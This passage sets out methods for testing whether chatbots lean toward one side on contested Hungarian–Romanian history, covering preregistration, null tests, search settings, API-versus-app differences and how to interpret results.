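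Preregistration is weaker when researchers can question the models beforehand, because they could try twenty wordings and preregister the one that makes a chatbot look biased. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the final test on the first suitable model released after registration. They tried this on two tasks with known answers, including estimating how much of a set of peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written. Across 20 models, about 73% of the false results they had produced by choosing settings did not recur on the next model.

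For a study of history, this works best as an addition. A lean that disappears in the next model may have come from the wording, or the company may have changed the chatbot. Repeating the study on both the old and new versions would help distinguish these causes.

### Testing the test

Before trusting a measured difference between two chatbots, the researcher can check that the method finds no difference between two samples of answers from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a *null test*. The researcher can also check that the method detects a deliberate change in framing, by telling a chatbot to answer as a Hungarian patriot. If the framing score hardly changes, either the chatbot ignored the instruction or the graders can't detect framing, and reading a few answers will show which.

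Failing to find a difference in lean between two chatbots does not prove that there is none. The researcher can decide in advance that a difference smaller than 0.1 is too small to matter, and then claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1. With 40 events, the interval would extend about 0.1 on each side of the estimate, so it would fit within those limits only if the estimate were almost exactly zero. The study could detect a large difference but would need more events to rule out a small one.

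If a question names both countries, half of the runs should name Hungary first and half should name Romania first. Graders should see the two reference versions in random order, labeled "Account 1" and "Account 2". The researcher could add a separate test that swaps the countries' names in the questions, but this makes sense only for an invented border incident.

### Search on and search off

Chatbots differ in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Searching raised GPT's average factuality rating on its 140 prompts from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but lowered Claude's on its 825 prompts from 3.41 to 3.29.

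The same chatbot may also search on one occasion and not on another. Hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that the raid had not happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reports that ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when given the same prompt on 5 January, two days after the raid. The Tow Center concludes that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistent use of search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. However, the web had also changed in those two days.

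In the Hungarian–Romanian study, the researcher should ask every question with search off and again with search available, and record whether the chatbot used it. Just comparing the answers that used search with those that didn't would be misleading, because chatbots tend to search when a question is hard. When search was optional, every model that Amani and colleagues tested did better on the prompts it answered without searching.

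Turning search off will probably affect answers about Transylvania in 1918 less than answers about this week's news. In Suzgun and colleagues' test of news questions, it raised Grok 4's errors from 0.8 to 12.2 a day. But even for an old event, search can bring in a one-sided page or a recent change in the record.

### Which chatbot did the study test?

Most studies query models through an *API*, which lets developers send prompts from their own programs. App users get the same model with the company's system prompt and other software added, or sometimes a different model.

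Full Fact's trial led to a dispute over this difference. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their article. The answers contained 39 major errors, including several models' claims that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission was real. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

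Google objected that the test had used outdated models through a developer channel that "isn't representative of how most people use AI". It had put the same claims to the Gemini website and said the answers consistently debunked them. OpenAI also pointed out that using an API differs from the usual ChatGPT experience, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

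The objection about the channel is fair, but Google's retest does not settle the matter. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's articles debunking many of these claims were already online. The website might have made the same mistakes before those articles were published. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also belonged to what was then Google's newest generation.

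In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the apps between March and May 2026. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed 2.1 points more often. This suggests that testing chatbots through the API does not necessarily make them look worse than they do in their apps. However, the researchers turned search off where they could, and search might have helped the apps with Full Fact's questions.

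Models can also rank differently in the app than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it in the app. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts to API requests made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the apps, but did not close the gap in accuracy. The companies don't disclose exactly which model an app uses, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models.

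A study of history can copy the precautions Wang and colleagues took. They switched off memory, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial, started a new chat for each question and sent the question through both channels within seconds of each other. Doing this for all 15,600 answers would be slow, and a company's terms may forbid automated use of its app. A random tenth of the questions would be enough to check whether the main results hold in the app.

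The researcher should record the exact version of each model and the date of every answer. This may not be enough, because companies make many updates silently, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. Repeating a few questions throughout the study can reveal such a change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It scored consistency separately from accuracy and from whether an answer was up to date.

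### What each result would suggest

No single number is enough to identify the cause of a difference. The following patterns are the most informative, and each has a check that could overturn the initial explanation for it.

| Result | Cause it supports | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same prompt vary widely, and the chatbots' averages are close | Chance, or guessing if the facts vary too, which semantic entropy can help to detect | A gap remains after subtracting the variation among runs |
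| A chatbot repeats the same false statement in every run, but its errors on other events favour neither side | A learned error | Its errors on other events also favour the same side |
| Gaps between two chatbots are large but change sign from event to event | Different knowledge or sources, without a difference in lean | The signs follow a pattern, such as one period or one kind of event |
| One chatbot stays on the same side across events, languages and neutral wordings | A built-in lean | The result disappears with other graders, or the reference account misplaces zero |
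| All the chatbots are on the same side by a similar amount | A shared lean | A second reference account, written by other historians, moves them to zero |
| Answers in each language move toward that country's version, with every translator | A language lean | The same shift appears on invented incidents, which would suggest a response to the user's apparent nationality |
| Errors increase in one language, on the controls as well, and favour neither side | Lower accuracy in that language | The errors on contested events favour one side |
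| Answers to neutral questions are balanced, and loaded wordings move them equally in both directions | The user's request | Loaded wordings work for only one side, which would suggest a lean |
| A shift appears only when search is on | The pages that search finds | The same shift appears with search off in the app |
| Older models give a former version of the record and newer ones the current version, whatever the company | Outdated information | Models of the same age differ by company |
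| A difference appears in the app but not through the API | The system prompt, other software in the app, or a different model | It disappears when the researcher sends both sets of questions at the same time |
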